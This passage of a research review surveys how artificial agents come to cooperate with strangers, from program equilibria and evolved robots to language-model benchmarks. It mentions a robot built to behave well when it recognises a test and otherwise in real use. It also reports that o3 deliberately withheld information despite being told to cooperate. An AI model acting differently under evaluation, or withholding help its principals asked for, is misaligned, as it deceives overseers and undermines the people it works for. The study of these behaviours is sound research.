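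Mutual refusal also remains stable, since an agent gains nothing by giving to a program that always refuses. Duclaux and colleagues analysed a set of eight programs in a donation game with c = 1 and b = 3. In some equilibria both programs always gave, in others both always refused, and in one both gave 61% of the time. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common, and every population reached full cooperation. This is encouraging, but the populations could contain only those eight programs. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

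### Agents that run the same model

Many language-model agents with different owners run the same model. If two agents are exact copies in identical positions, they may well make the same choice. Both then get 2 if they give and 1 if they don't, which seems to be a reason to give.

Suppose an agent expects its partner to match its choice with probability s, whichever choice it makes. Its expected payoff is 2s from giving and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s from refusing, so giving is better when s is above three quarters.

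The usual objection is that the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so the agent gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the copy does. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) looks at the choices of the owners who design the agents. Suppose each agent can see how similar the other is to itself and gives only when the similarity is high. An owner who reprograms their agent to refuse also makes it look less similar, so the other agent refuses too and the owner ends up worse off. This argument works without an unusual theory of choice, provided that someone can measure the similarity reliably.

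Two agents that share a model aren't necessarily copies, because their owners add their own instructions, and one owner may tell its agent never to give anything away. CoopEval also suggests that copies don't cooperate automatically. It paired some agents with others running the same model, though the instructions mentioned only "another player". In the plain prisoner's dilemma, copies of the newer models generally both refused to cooperate. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if they had known they were playing copies.

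### Checking that the code is real

All of this assumes that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each owner can replace its program with one that looks the same to the stranger but takes whatever action the owner likes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents therefore refuse, just as they would if they couldn't read each other's code.

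Testing a stranger's behaviour instead has a similar weakness. An owner could build a robot that shares charge when it recognises a test and refuses in real meetings, so tests are useful only if the robot can't tell the difference.

Owners may also have good reasons not to reveal their code, which could contain methods that a competitor would copy or the highest price that the agent is willing to pay. Duclaux and colleagues' other experiments suggest that partial information can be enough for cooperation. Each program received a signal about which of the eight programs it faced, and the experiments varied how much of the uncertainty the signal removed. When programs needed to be 80% sure that they faced a suitable partner, mutual refusal was the only equilibrium if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it.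 Programs that needed to be only 50% sure could cooperate when the signal removed 7% or 14% of the uncertainty, depending on its type. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete information to cooperate.

These percentages measure how well a program can pick out its partner from eight known candidates, not what share of the partner's code it sees. A real stranger could be running any program. If it runs a language model, another agent couldn't easily predict what it will do, even with full access to the model's internal numbers.

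### How language-model agents use these arrangements

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues used language-model agents to compare contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels so that the agents couldn't recognise a famous game by name.

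The agents played four games. The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs used above. In the public goods game, three agents could contribute to a pool that multiplied contributions by 1.5 and split them equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from $2 to $5, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense. Both therefore had a reason to keep undercutting until they reached $2. In the trust game, one agent decided whether to invest more money with another, which decided whether to share the returns.

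Under repetition, the same agents kept playing together and saw the last three rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent history. A fuller version also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on the proposals. They then decided whether to sign the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator.

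The researchers ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the table, 0% is the average payoff when everyone refuses to cooperate and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The single-game figures come from rescaling the published averages.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
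|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement, the newer models refused to cooperate almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80% of the time. The others took advantage of it, and it earned less than it would have if everyone had refused.

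Contracts had the highest average, mostly because they did far better than anything else in the public goods game. In the trust game, they did worse than mediators and repetition, and most models had trouble designing a contract that worked. The difference between contracts and mediators also came largely from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest.

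Contracts can also hurt an agent by binding it to bad terms. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each agent gets when nobody contributes, though its result varied a lot between runs. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would get from full cooperation. Contract payments only move points between agents, so some agents were gaining from terms that others had accepted.

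### Why changing partners hurt

Cooperation fell from 59% to 32% when agents changed partners every round, even though they could see each new partner's record. In theory, such records can sustain full cooperation, so the gap comes from how the models used them. Models often wrote that they were unsure what the other agent intended, and they refused 80% to 100% of the time when a partner had refused in its previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

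That last result doesn't show that newcomers would do well among established agents, because the experiment never put one there. Agents lacked a history only in the first round, when all of them were new.

Agents that saw the fuller history cooperated less than those that saw only their partner's own record. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also tended to work better when the researchers showed fewer past rounds or lowered the chance of another round. A lower chance of another round should make a good record less valuable, so the models don't seem to have weighed future gains very accurately. A shorter, clearer record might work better for such agents than a complete one.

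### What selection changed

The last column of the table shows payoffs after 1,000 simulated steps in which models that earned more became more common. Without an arrangement, selection removed the more cooperative agents and payoffs fell to 2%. With repetition, mediators or contracts, payoffs rose to nearly 100%.

Selection changed the mix of models, mainly by reducing the share that handled the arrangements badly. It didn't train any model to cooperate. In the public goods game with contracts, for instance, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the original mix and the second-lowest after selection, once there were fewer agents to profit from. The result therefore shows that cooperation can last among self-interested agents that understand the rules, but not that it would survive a new model built to exploit them.

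### Enforcement, understanding and fees

The test assumed that every arrangement worked as described. Agents that owed a payment always paid it, and mediators always followed their announced rules. In the reputation arrangement, histories were accurate and no agent could change its name. Contracts and mediators were free.

Suppose an agent that breaks the contract in the first example pays the 2-point penalty only with probability r. By refusing, it saves 1 point and expects to lose 2r, so the contract works only if r is above one half. A 10-point penalty would need to be collected only slightly more than 10% of the time. But a robot that failed to give because of a loose contact would also owe 10 points, and a robot that is nearly out of power may have nothing to pay with.

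In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, contracts raised the average payoff from 1.10 to 1.84, so a contract fee of 0.75 per agent would have cancelled the gain. Few owners would pay to draw up a contract over a small amount of battery charge. Running a program also takes computing time, and *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* models this by reducing an agent's payoff the longer its program runs.

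The weaker models struggled to delegate even with clear instructions, so the assumption that agents understand the rules did not fully hold. Real contracts may be harder to understand because they are longer and a stranger may have written them.

Singh and Pandey's energy market needs less enforcement than the contracts in CoopEval, because the buyer pays unit by unit. But somebody has to run the ledger, and both robots have to be able to reach it. If they meet where there is no connection, the robot with spare charge has to decide whether to help the stranger without a contract.

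## Do agents come to share through evolution or learning?

Without a contract, a robot's treatment of a stranger depends on its controller, the program that turns sensor readings into actions. Designers can write a controller by hand, evolve one, or let the robot learn by trial and error. To evolve a controller, they test many versions, copy those that score best and add small random changes. Researchers have used both evolution and learning to see whether agents start to share without being programmed to.

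### Evolution among relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when evolution favours an animal that gives something up for another. Under Hamilton's rule, giving spreads when

rb > c,

where b and c measure the effect on each animal's number of offspring. The relatedness r is, roughly, how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same genes. The giver still loses c, but its genes gain if enough of the benefit goes to other carriers. Dividing by b gives r > c/b. This has the same form as the condition for direct reciprocity, with relatedness in place of the chance of meeting again.

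Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots. Eight robots searched a small arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A neural network controlled each robot, and 33 "genes" set the strengths of its adjustable connections. One of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. A robot that kept the reward scored c, while a robot that shared it scored nothing and the other seven divided b equally.

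Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning robots. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one copy of another, each of the seven has six clones among its seven companions, and the eighth robot has none. On average, 75% of a robot's companions are its clones, so r is about 0.75. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for each combination. Robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genes. The robots couldn't recognise their clones or remember past meetings.

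After 500 generations, sharing was common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, robots shared about half of their food on average, as they had at the start, but the amount varied widely between populations. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing, even when an item was worth a hundred times as much to the others as to its finder. They would all have scored far more if every robot had shared, but a robot that kept its food still outscored its companions.

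*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast. Robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help often, whereas those with random, unrelated partners became efficient foragers that hardly helped. The best of these foragers helped less often when they could see their partners than they did by accident when the researchers made their partners invisible, so they were actively avoiding cooperation. The robots had no memory either, which ruled out direct reciprocity.

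Under Hamilton's rule, a stranger with a different design can expect little help, because relatedness (r) is then about zero. However, relatedness doesn't have to come from family ties. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that, in its most general form, the rule covers any cause that makes carriers of a trait more likely to help one another. Two robots with different owners may run the same commercial software. If that software sells better when its users' robots do well, its maker has a reason to have them help each other, even if neither owner cares about the other's robot. The robots would have to recognise the software reliably, or they would also help robots that don't run it.

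### Tags and favouritism

Agents often can't check each other's software, but they can see a badge or a brand name. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Hammond and Axelrod simulated agents that each had one of four arbitrary tags. Each agent also inherited one rule for partners with its own tag and another for partners with a different tag. It could therefore help everyone, nobody, only its own group or only other groups.

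The agents lived on a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose opposite edges joined up. In each round, a new agent with random traits arrived, and every agent decided whether to help each of its neighbours (at most four). Each agent began the round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowered the helper's chance by one percentage point and raised the neighbour's by three. Offspring were placed in an empty cell next to their parent and inherited its traits, with occasional mutations. Each agent also had a 10% chance of dying in each round.

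After 2,000 rounds, about three quarters of the agents helped only their own group, and doubling or halving the main settings made little difference. The agents had no memory, so they could not have learned to refuse strangers from bad experiences. Refusal spread because it worked, which counts against hospitality. A new arrival's tag had nothing to do with whether it would help. Tags became a clue to behaviour only as families with the same tag and the same inherited rules spread across the grid.

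At the borders between groups, agents that helped everyone gave to neighbours from other groups, while those that helped only their own group accepted this help without returning it. When reruns of the model left out agents that favoured their own group, those that helped everyone made up 84% of the population. A world with only universal helpers supported about 6% more agents than one where every agent favoured its own group. Hospitality was therefore slightly better for the population, but favouritism outcompeted it when both were present.

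The result depends heavily on where the agents live. The table compares the original model with a version in which agents still have four meetings a round, but with partners from anywhere in the population.

| Partners | Help nobody | Help only other groups | Help only own group | Help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 8% | 2% | 75% | 15% |
| Random | 86% | 3% | 10% | 1% |

Offspring settle beside their parents, so an agent's neighbours are mostly relatives. About 75% of meetings in the original model are between relatives, and a neighbour with the same tag is a relative 89% of the time. Since c/b is one third, by Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping such a neighbour. The grid alone is enough to produce cooperation, as about 80% of agents on it help their neighbours even without tags. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* likewise finds that more cooperation evolves when groups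 are dropped from the model.

Tags help agents avoid giving to non-relatives. Because 95% of related neighbours have the same tag, an agent that refuses other groups rarely refuses its family. Once offspring get a different tag from their parent about 30% of the time, agents that help everyone overtake those that favour their own group. The same happens if agents mistake half of their own group for outsiders. Agents that can recognise relatives directly largely replace those that rely on tags.

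A warehouse where each company's robots work mostly among themselves is somewhat like the grid, if each company copies the controller that does best there. Robots could then evolve to favour their own brand. A busy street, where robots meet machines from many companies, is closer to the random version, and selection there would favour robots that help nobody. Neither setting favours helping outsiders, but the model leaves out repeated dealings and public records, both of which can make such help worthwhile.

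### Learning to trade around a campfire

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring it more reward. Its behaviour can change without it reproducing. Garbus and Pollack (2023) used this method in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to see whether four agents would learn to trade without a built-in way to do so.

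The agents moved around a grid with fruit on one side and greens on the other. At each step, an agent ate a tenth of a unit of each food it was carrying. It scored 1 point if it ate both kinds and 0.1 if it ate one. It could pick up all the food on its square or put down half a unit. At night, an agent in the dark lost up to 10 points a step, but a campfire in the middle kept a small area safe. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own score.

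The agents first learned to gather one food by day and wait by the fire at night. They sat there without trading for roughly 45,000 more rounds of training. Then they began to exchange small amounts, and eventually formed two pairs. Each pair exchanged about 1.5 units of each food per night, close to the practical maximum.

To trade, two agents stood a square apart, and each put down half a unit of food. They then swapped places and picked up what the other had left. The distance protected them, because an agent whose partner put nothing down had time to take its own food back. Garbus and Pollack took control of agents and tried to cheat their partners by taking back an offering at the last moment or by grabbing food without leaving any, but they failed with every pair.

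Direct reciprocity can explain why the trades lasted. Garbus and Pollack estimate that an agent gained about 5 points from an exchange and gave up food worth 0.5. Because the food was worth a tenth of the gain, even a 10% chance of another exchange makes giving worthwhile. The agents usually made several exchanges with the same partner each night.

The pairs defended themselves less well against third parties. When Garbus and Pollack sent an agent from one pair to interfere with another, it took food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief entirely. Others wouldn't start trading while an outsider stood next to them, or stopped for the night after the first theft.

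In another training run, a pink agent dropped some greens for an orange agent, then walked away and traded with a blue one. When the researchers took control of the pink agent and stopped it from leaving the greens, the orange agent got in the way of the trade. The gift was therefore closer to an exchange for being left alone than to generosity. Garbus and Pollack compare it to tolerated theft, in which animals let others take food because it isn't worth defending.

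Real gifts appeared when one food was more plentiful than the other. Early in training, agents with more than they could eat sometimes dropped the surplus and got nothing back. They lost nothing by giving it away, since they would never have eaten it. Agents with the scarcer food then began to offer some in return, which rewarded further gifts, and the two sides ended up exchanging roughly equal amounts. A habit of giving away useless surplus can therefore help trade start.

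Trade didn't develop properly without a strong reason to gather at the fire. With a maximum night penalty of 3 instead of 10, agents stayed out to collect both foods themselves, traded less and scored lower overall. With no penalty, some gave away surplus food but almost none gave anything back. Garbus and Pollack conclude that agents need long periods together to discover exchange. The experiment only partly supports this, because the heavy penalty also made it harder for agents to gather both foods alone, so they needed partners more.

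The results are less encouraging for trade between agents who aren't usual partners. Garbus and Pollack kept the agents' usual partners away from the fire to see whether the remaining agents would trade across pairs. Some traded almost as much as usual, some exchanged half a unit, and many exchanged nothing. These agents were not complete strangers, since they had spent thousands of simulated nights around the same fire.

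### Tying one agent's reward to another's energy

The campfire agents traded because they got something back. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied agents that could give food to a partner that had nothing to offer in return. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its internal state, such as temperature, within a safe range. Each agent had an energy level and a "drive" that measured how far that level was from its target. The agent earned reward by reducing its drive.

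The researchers compared four kinds of agent. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy level, an ability they call cognitive empathy. The third couldn't see that level, but half of the partner's drive counted towards its own, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both.

In the simplest environment, one agent had unlimited food and could either eat or pass some to a partner that had no other source. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and at every step an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it ate. The episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps. Agents of the first two kinds rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Agents with affective empathy kept both alive much longer. Those that could also see the partner's energy were more likely to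 pass food when the partner was low, while those that couldn't passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it.

An agent's drive is about 3 when its energy is low and close to 0 when it is high. Suppose the agent with food is high and its partner is low. If the agent passes the food instead of eating it, it has a 10% chance of becoming low, so its own drive rises by about 0.3 on average, while its partner's drive falls by 3. If the agent gives no weight to its partner's drive, passing food only makes it worse off, even if it can see that its partner is low. If it gives half weight to its partner's drive, it gains 1.5 and loses 0.3. Any weight above 0.1 would make passing food worthwhile if the agent looks one step ahead. This is Hamilton's rule with a programmed weight in place of relatedness.

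The second environment required more effort because the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to its partner at the other end. In the most realistic version, the agent saw its partner's energy level only indirectly, through five numbers that Yoshida and Man compare to a facial expression. It learned what the numbers meant by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. The table shows how many steps both agents lasted on average, over 20 training runs, with and without this learning.

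| Agent with food | Learned to read expressions | Didn't learn to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's expression only | 356 | 368 |
| Partner's estimated drive counts | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A partner that starts at its target and never eats runs out after 333 steps, so agents that only saw the expression hardly helped. The difference between the last two rows in the middle column could be due to chance, since their margins of error overlap. Yoshida and Man didn't expect agents with an untrained reader to help as much as they did, and they leave the reason open.

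In the third environment, both agents could move around a field, find food and pass it to each other. An agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until the other fed it, and accidents sometimes left one stranded. Although either agent might therefore need the other's help later, only agents whose drives were linked learned to help. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the study, found the same pattern in all three environments.

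### Concern for others or a different reward?

The affective agents helped because the researchers had included the partner's shortage in each agent's own score. The result therefore shows what happens when a designer changes the reward, not that self-interested agents come to care about others. Evolution arguably did something similar to mammals, many of which find another animal's distress unpleasant, and people don't usually call a mother's concern for her child fake just because it evolved.

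Giving the agent another way to improve its score could show whether it is concerned for its partner or only reducing its own estimated drive. If it could switch off the sensor that reads its partner's energy, an agent that was only reducing its own drive might do that instead of fetching food, while one concerned for its partner would still help. The agents in these experiments had no such choice, so their behaviour fits either description. A stranded robot benefits in both cases, as long as helping is the easiest way for the other robot to improve its score.

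The finding that seeing a partner's need isn't enough to make an agent share also depends on the reward. The agents earned reward only for moving closer to their target energy. Over an episode, these rewards add up to roughly the starting drive minus the final drive, however long the episode lasts. A selfish agent therefore had little reason to prolong the episode by feeding its partner, even though the episode ended for both when the partner ran out of energy. If an agent had also earned a point for every step it survived, it could have learned to feed its partner out of self-interest.

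Strangers would also be harder to understand. Both agents in the study turned energy into expressions in the same way, so each could understand its partner by studying itself. A robot from another manufacturer may signal a low battery differently, and it could easily exploit an agent with a linked reward by sending a false signal.

### Why learned sharing can fail with strangers

Agents that train together learn habits that suit one another. Suppose that agents from one training run offer food by putting it down and take it back if their partner does nothing for two steps, while agents from another run take three steps to respond. Agents from the same run trade well with each other. But when an agent from the first run makes an offer to one from the second, it withdraws the food before the other responds. Both would have benefited from the trade, and each may now treat the other as a cheat.

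*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents that won every game with their training partners could lose every game with new ones. In its own experiments, however, agents that each learned separately, using a standard method, coped with new teammates about as well as agents that had trained with a rotating set of partners. Failure with strangers is therefore not inevitable, even without special training, but this result comes from one environment.

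Researchers call the general problem ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) noted that robot teams normally agree on a shared language and a plan in advance, and challenged the field to build agents that could work with unfamiliar teammates that other people had programmed. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the idea in 2005, and Stone and colleagues formally defined it.

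Researchers usually train an agent with many different partners, in the hope that a stranger will resemble one of them. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an agent learned to play Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together. It grouped partners by their style of play, worked out which style a new partner was using and adjusted its own play. Overall, it did better than existing methods with unfamiliar agents and worked well with people. But the claim covers only partners whose strategies are similar to the ones it encountered in training.

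Agents still struggle with partners outside that range. *CooT* (2025) notes that matching a stranger to a known type can fail when the stranger does something new. It instead uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to adapt to a partner from a few recent interactions. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) argues that training with a population of partners often produces skills that suit one task and don't adapt much beyond those partners. It proposes testing new partners and new surroundings separately, since an agent may handle one but not the other.

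Ad hoc teamwork normally assumes that the agents share a reward, so it tests whether an agent knows how to help a stranger, not whether it has a reason to. A delivery robot could align its charging contacts well with those of an unfamiliar machine and still refuse to give it any charge.

### Tests with strangers whose goals differ

Many of the games in Melting Pot, a set of about 50 simulated environments, place trained agents among unfamiliar ones whose interests only partly match their own. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes Melting Pot as a test of whether cooperation carries over to new situations. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) explains one of the games, Clean Up, in which seven players collect apples from an orchard.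 The apples keep growing only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. A player that cleans helps everyone but misses the chance to pick apples. An agent that has learned to take turns with its training partners may end up doing all the cleaning in a group whose other members never clean.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to language-model agents. It analysed a 2024 contest with five kinds of social situation, including haggling and collective action by workers. Contestants wrote the code around a language model (to give an agent a memory, for example) but didn't supply the model itself, so a team couldn't win by paying for a stronger one. The final tests used situations and partners that the contestants hadn't seen.

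Each agent was tested as both a resident and a visitor. In "resident" tests, copies of the agent formed the majority, and a few agents with a different strategy joined them. These tests could show whether the group kept cooperating after selfish agents arrived. In "visitor" tests, the agent joined a majority that followed another strategy, so it had to work out the local customs. An agent can do well in one role and badly in the other. For instance, a trusting agent may fit in easily with a cooperative majority but give free riders whatever they want when they join its own group.

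Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Agents with newer models may do better. Enforcing norms matters for hospitality because a group that can't deal with free riders may have to refuse newcomers to protect itself. The contest's designers chose situations in which an agent could achieve its own goal only by finding a way to benefit others too. They didn't test whether agents would help without getting anything in return, which matters because a robot about to run out of power may have nothing to offer.

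## Do language-model agents help one another by default?

A language model learns habits from human writing and from training as a helpful assistant, so an agent built on it has those habits before its owner gives it any task. If they include helping other agents, the agent might help a stranger that has no contract with it, no good record and no prospect of returning the help. Recent experiments have produced widely different results. Some agents never gave anything, while others contributed to a fund that benefited nobody.

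### When sharing is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten agents worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four particular pieces. A public directory showed who held what. An agent could send a copy of any piece and still keep it, so the cost c of the donation game was zero, which removed the usual reason to refuse to help. The prompt told every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate, although an agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted.

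A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, sending whatever others asked for and submitting each task when it was ready. Eight language models, each tested in groups of ten copies, achieved between 5.8% and 78.9% of that total. OpenAI's o3 managed 16.9%, while the weaker o3-mini managed 50.4%.

A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to send information or that they were bad at asking for it and submitting tasks. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, and the agents decided whether to reply. In another, the agents asked and the system answered every request truthfully. The table shows the results as a share of the 204 tasks. The last two columns give the results when the researchers spelled out the best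 procedure or paid agents for sharing.

| Model | Ordinary version | Requests automated | Replies automated | Procedure spelled out | Paid to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
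| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash shared information when asked but was bad at requesting it, since it did well only when the system sent requests on its behalf. o3 was good at requesting information but did not readily share it. It did almost perfectly when the system supplied the replies, so it could clearly do the tasks, but automated requests didn't help it at all. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

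The agents' private notes support this conclusion for o3. About 39% of o3's notes explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The figure was 8% for GPT-5-mini and zero for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A model's notes may justify a choice rather than cause it, but o3's are consistent with its behaviour. Even moderate withholding greatly hinders the agents because each task needs four pieces of information. When requests were automated, o3 answered 62% of them. If each request independently had a 62% chance of being answered, an agent would get all four pieces at the first attempt only 15% of the time.

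The conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. Its notes hardly ever mentioned withholding, and it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version. Automating the requests should have made its work easier, but its score fell from 50% to 17%. It answered fewer requests, and it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%. The automated requests may have overwhelmed it. With the same automation, o3 also failed to submit more than half of its ready tasks, a failure unrelated to willingness to share.

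Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of what a task earned, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed. The instructions told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. According to Yadav and colleagues, payments help unwilling models and instructions help those that struggle with the work. But GPT-5-mini, which they count as unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from the payment, as did o3-mini. Some agents may have failed to share because they didn't see sharing as part of the job.

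All eight models are from 2025, and every agent in a group ran the same model. The researchers found no correlation between a model's general ability and its score, but eight models are too few to rule one out. The agents were also colleagues who dealt with each other in every round. The study shows that some models fail to help even in very favourable conditions, but it doesn't show how they would treat a stranger.

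### Strangers who never meet again

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024; shorter version published in 2025) tested cooperation between strangers. Twelve agents running the same model began with 10 units each. In each of twelve rounds they formed pairs, and one agent in each pair could give the other any amount, of which the recipient received double. No two agents met twice. Each agent's goal was to finish with as many units as possible, so the only selfish reason to give was to look generous to later partners. A donor could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much that agent's recipient had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

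The richer half of the agents then survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the survivors for another game. Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs and then collapsed. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to establish one.

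No agent has a record in the first round, so the strategies also show how agents learned to treat newcomers. In the examples that Vallinder and Hughes print, the opening gift rose from 40% of an agent's resources in the first generation to 62% in the tenth for Claude, and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o.

These changes may not come from selection alone. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have pushed the strategies in one direction whenever it rewrote them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) checks for this drift by adding a version without selection, but it uses a market whose rules the agents don't know, so it can't show whether the donor game had the same drift. The donor-game results are now mainly of historical interest, because all three models date from 2024.

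*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart with newer models. Its agents also never met the same partner twice, and each aimed to maximise its own long-run payoff. In the basic version, only the donor and the recipient knew whether the donor had given, so an agent couldn't earn a good reputation. Six of the eight models never gave. GPT-4o Mini gave in 36% of meetings and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8%.

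In another version, the recipient posted a public comment about the donor after each meeting. The models then donated in 60% to 100% of meetings. The four that reason before answering followed the incentives most closely. They never donated when there were no comments, and mostly refused even with comments if they knew when the game would end. Some of the other models kept donating when it no longer benefited them.

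The comments also protected the group fairly well. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused, the others gave to it less and less. Two agents that praised each other and made false complaints about everyone else usually ended up worse off than the honest agents. Replacing the comments with a 1 or a 0, without explaining what the digits meant, sharply reduced cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues got much less cooperation with only records of past actions. Written comments may therefore help language-model agents cooperate, though the two studies also used different models and prompts.

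### Fixed neighbours and changing ones

A network lets researchers compare repeated partners with changing ones. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a prisoner's dilemma that people had played in an earlier experiment. One network was a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each round, an agent either cooperated with all its neighbours or refused them all. It earned 7 points from each cooperating neighbour if it cooperated too, and 10 if it refused. It earned nothing from a neighbour that refused, whatever it chose itself, so refusing was less tempting than in the donation game, where refusing always saves c.

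In the control versions, the network changed every round, so agents mostly faced partners they didn't know. The table shows how often people and agents cooperated on average.

| Network | Neighbours | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Grid | Changing | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Uneven | Fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Uneven | Changing | 32.2% | 36.1% |

People cooperated less when their neighbours kept changing, as direct reciprocity predicts. The agents also cooperated less on the grid, but slightly more on the uneven network. That increase may be due to chance, since the comparison seems to rest on very few simulated runs.

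The averages overstate how closely the agents resembled people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models, which cooperated at very different levels, and the table shows only the Llama 4 model, which they selected because it came closest to the human data. Its agents also varied much less than people did. On the grid with fixed neighbours, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points among agents and 17 among people. An agent asking people for help may find someone unusually generous after a few refusals, but if it asks agents that all run one model and the first refuses, the others are more likely to refuse too.

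### Paying when nobody benefits

Agents can look generous when they are only following a habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a collective-risk dilemma. The same six players began with 40 units each and played ten rounds, and each could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a fund per round. If the fund didn't reach 120 units by the end, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p.

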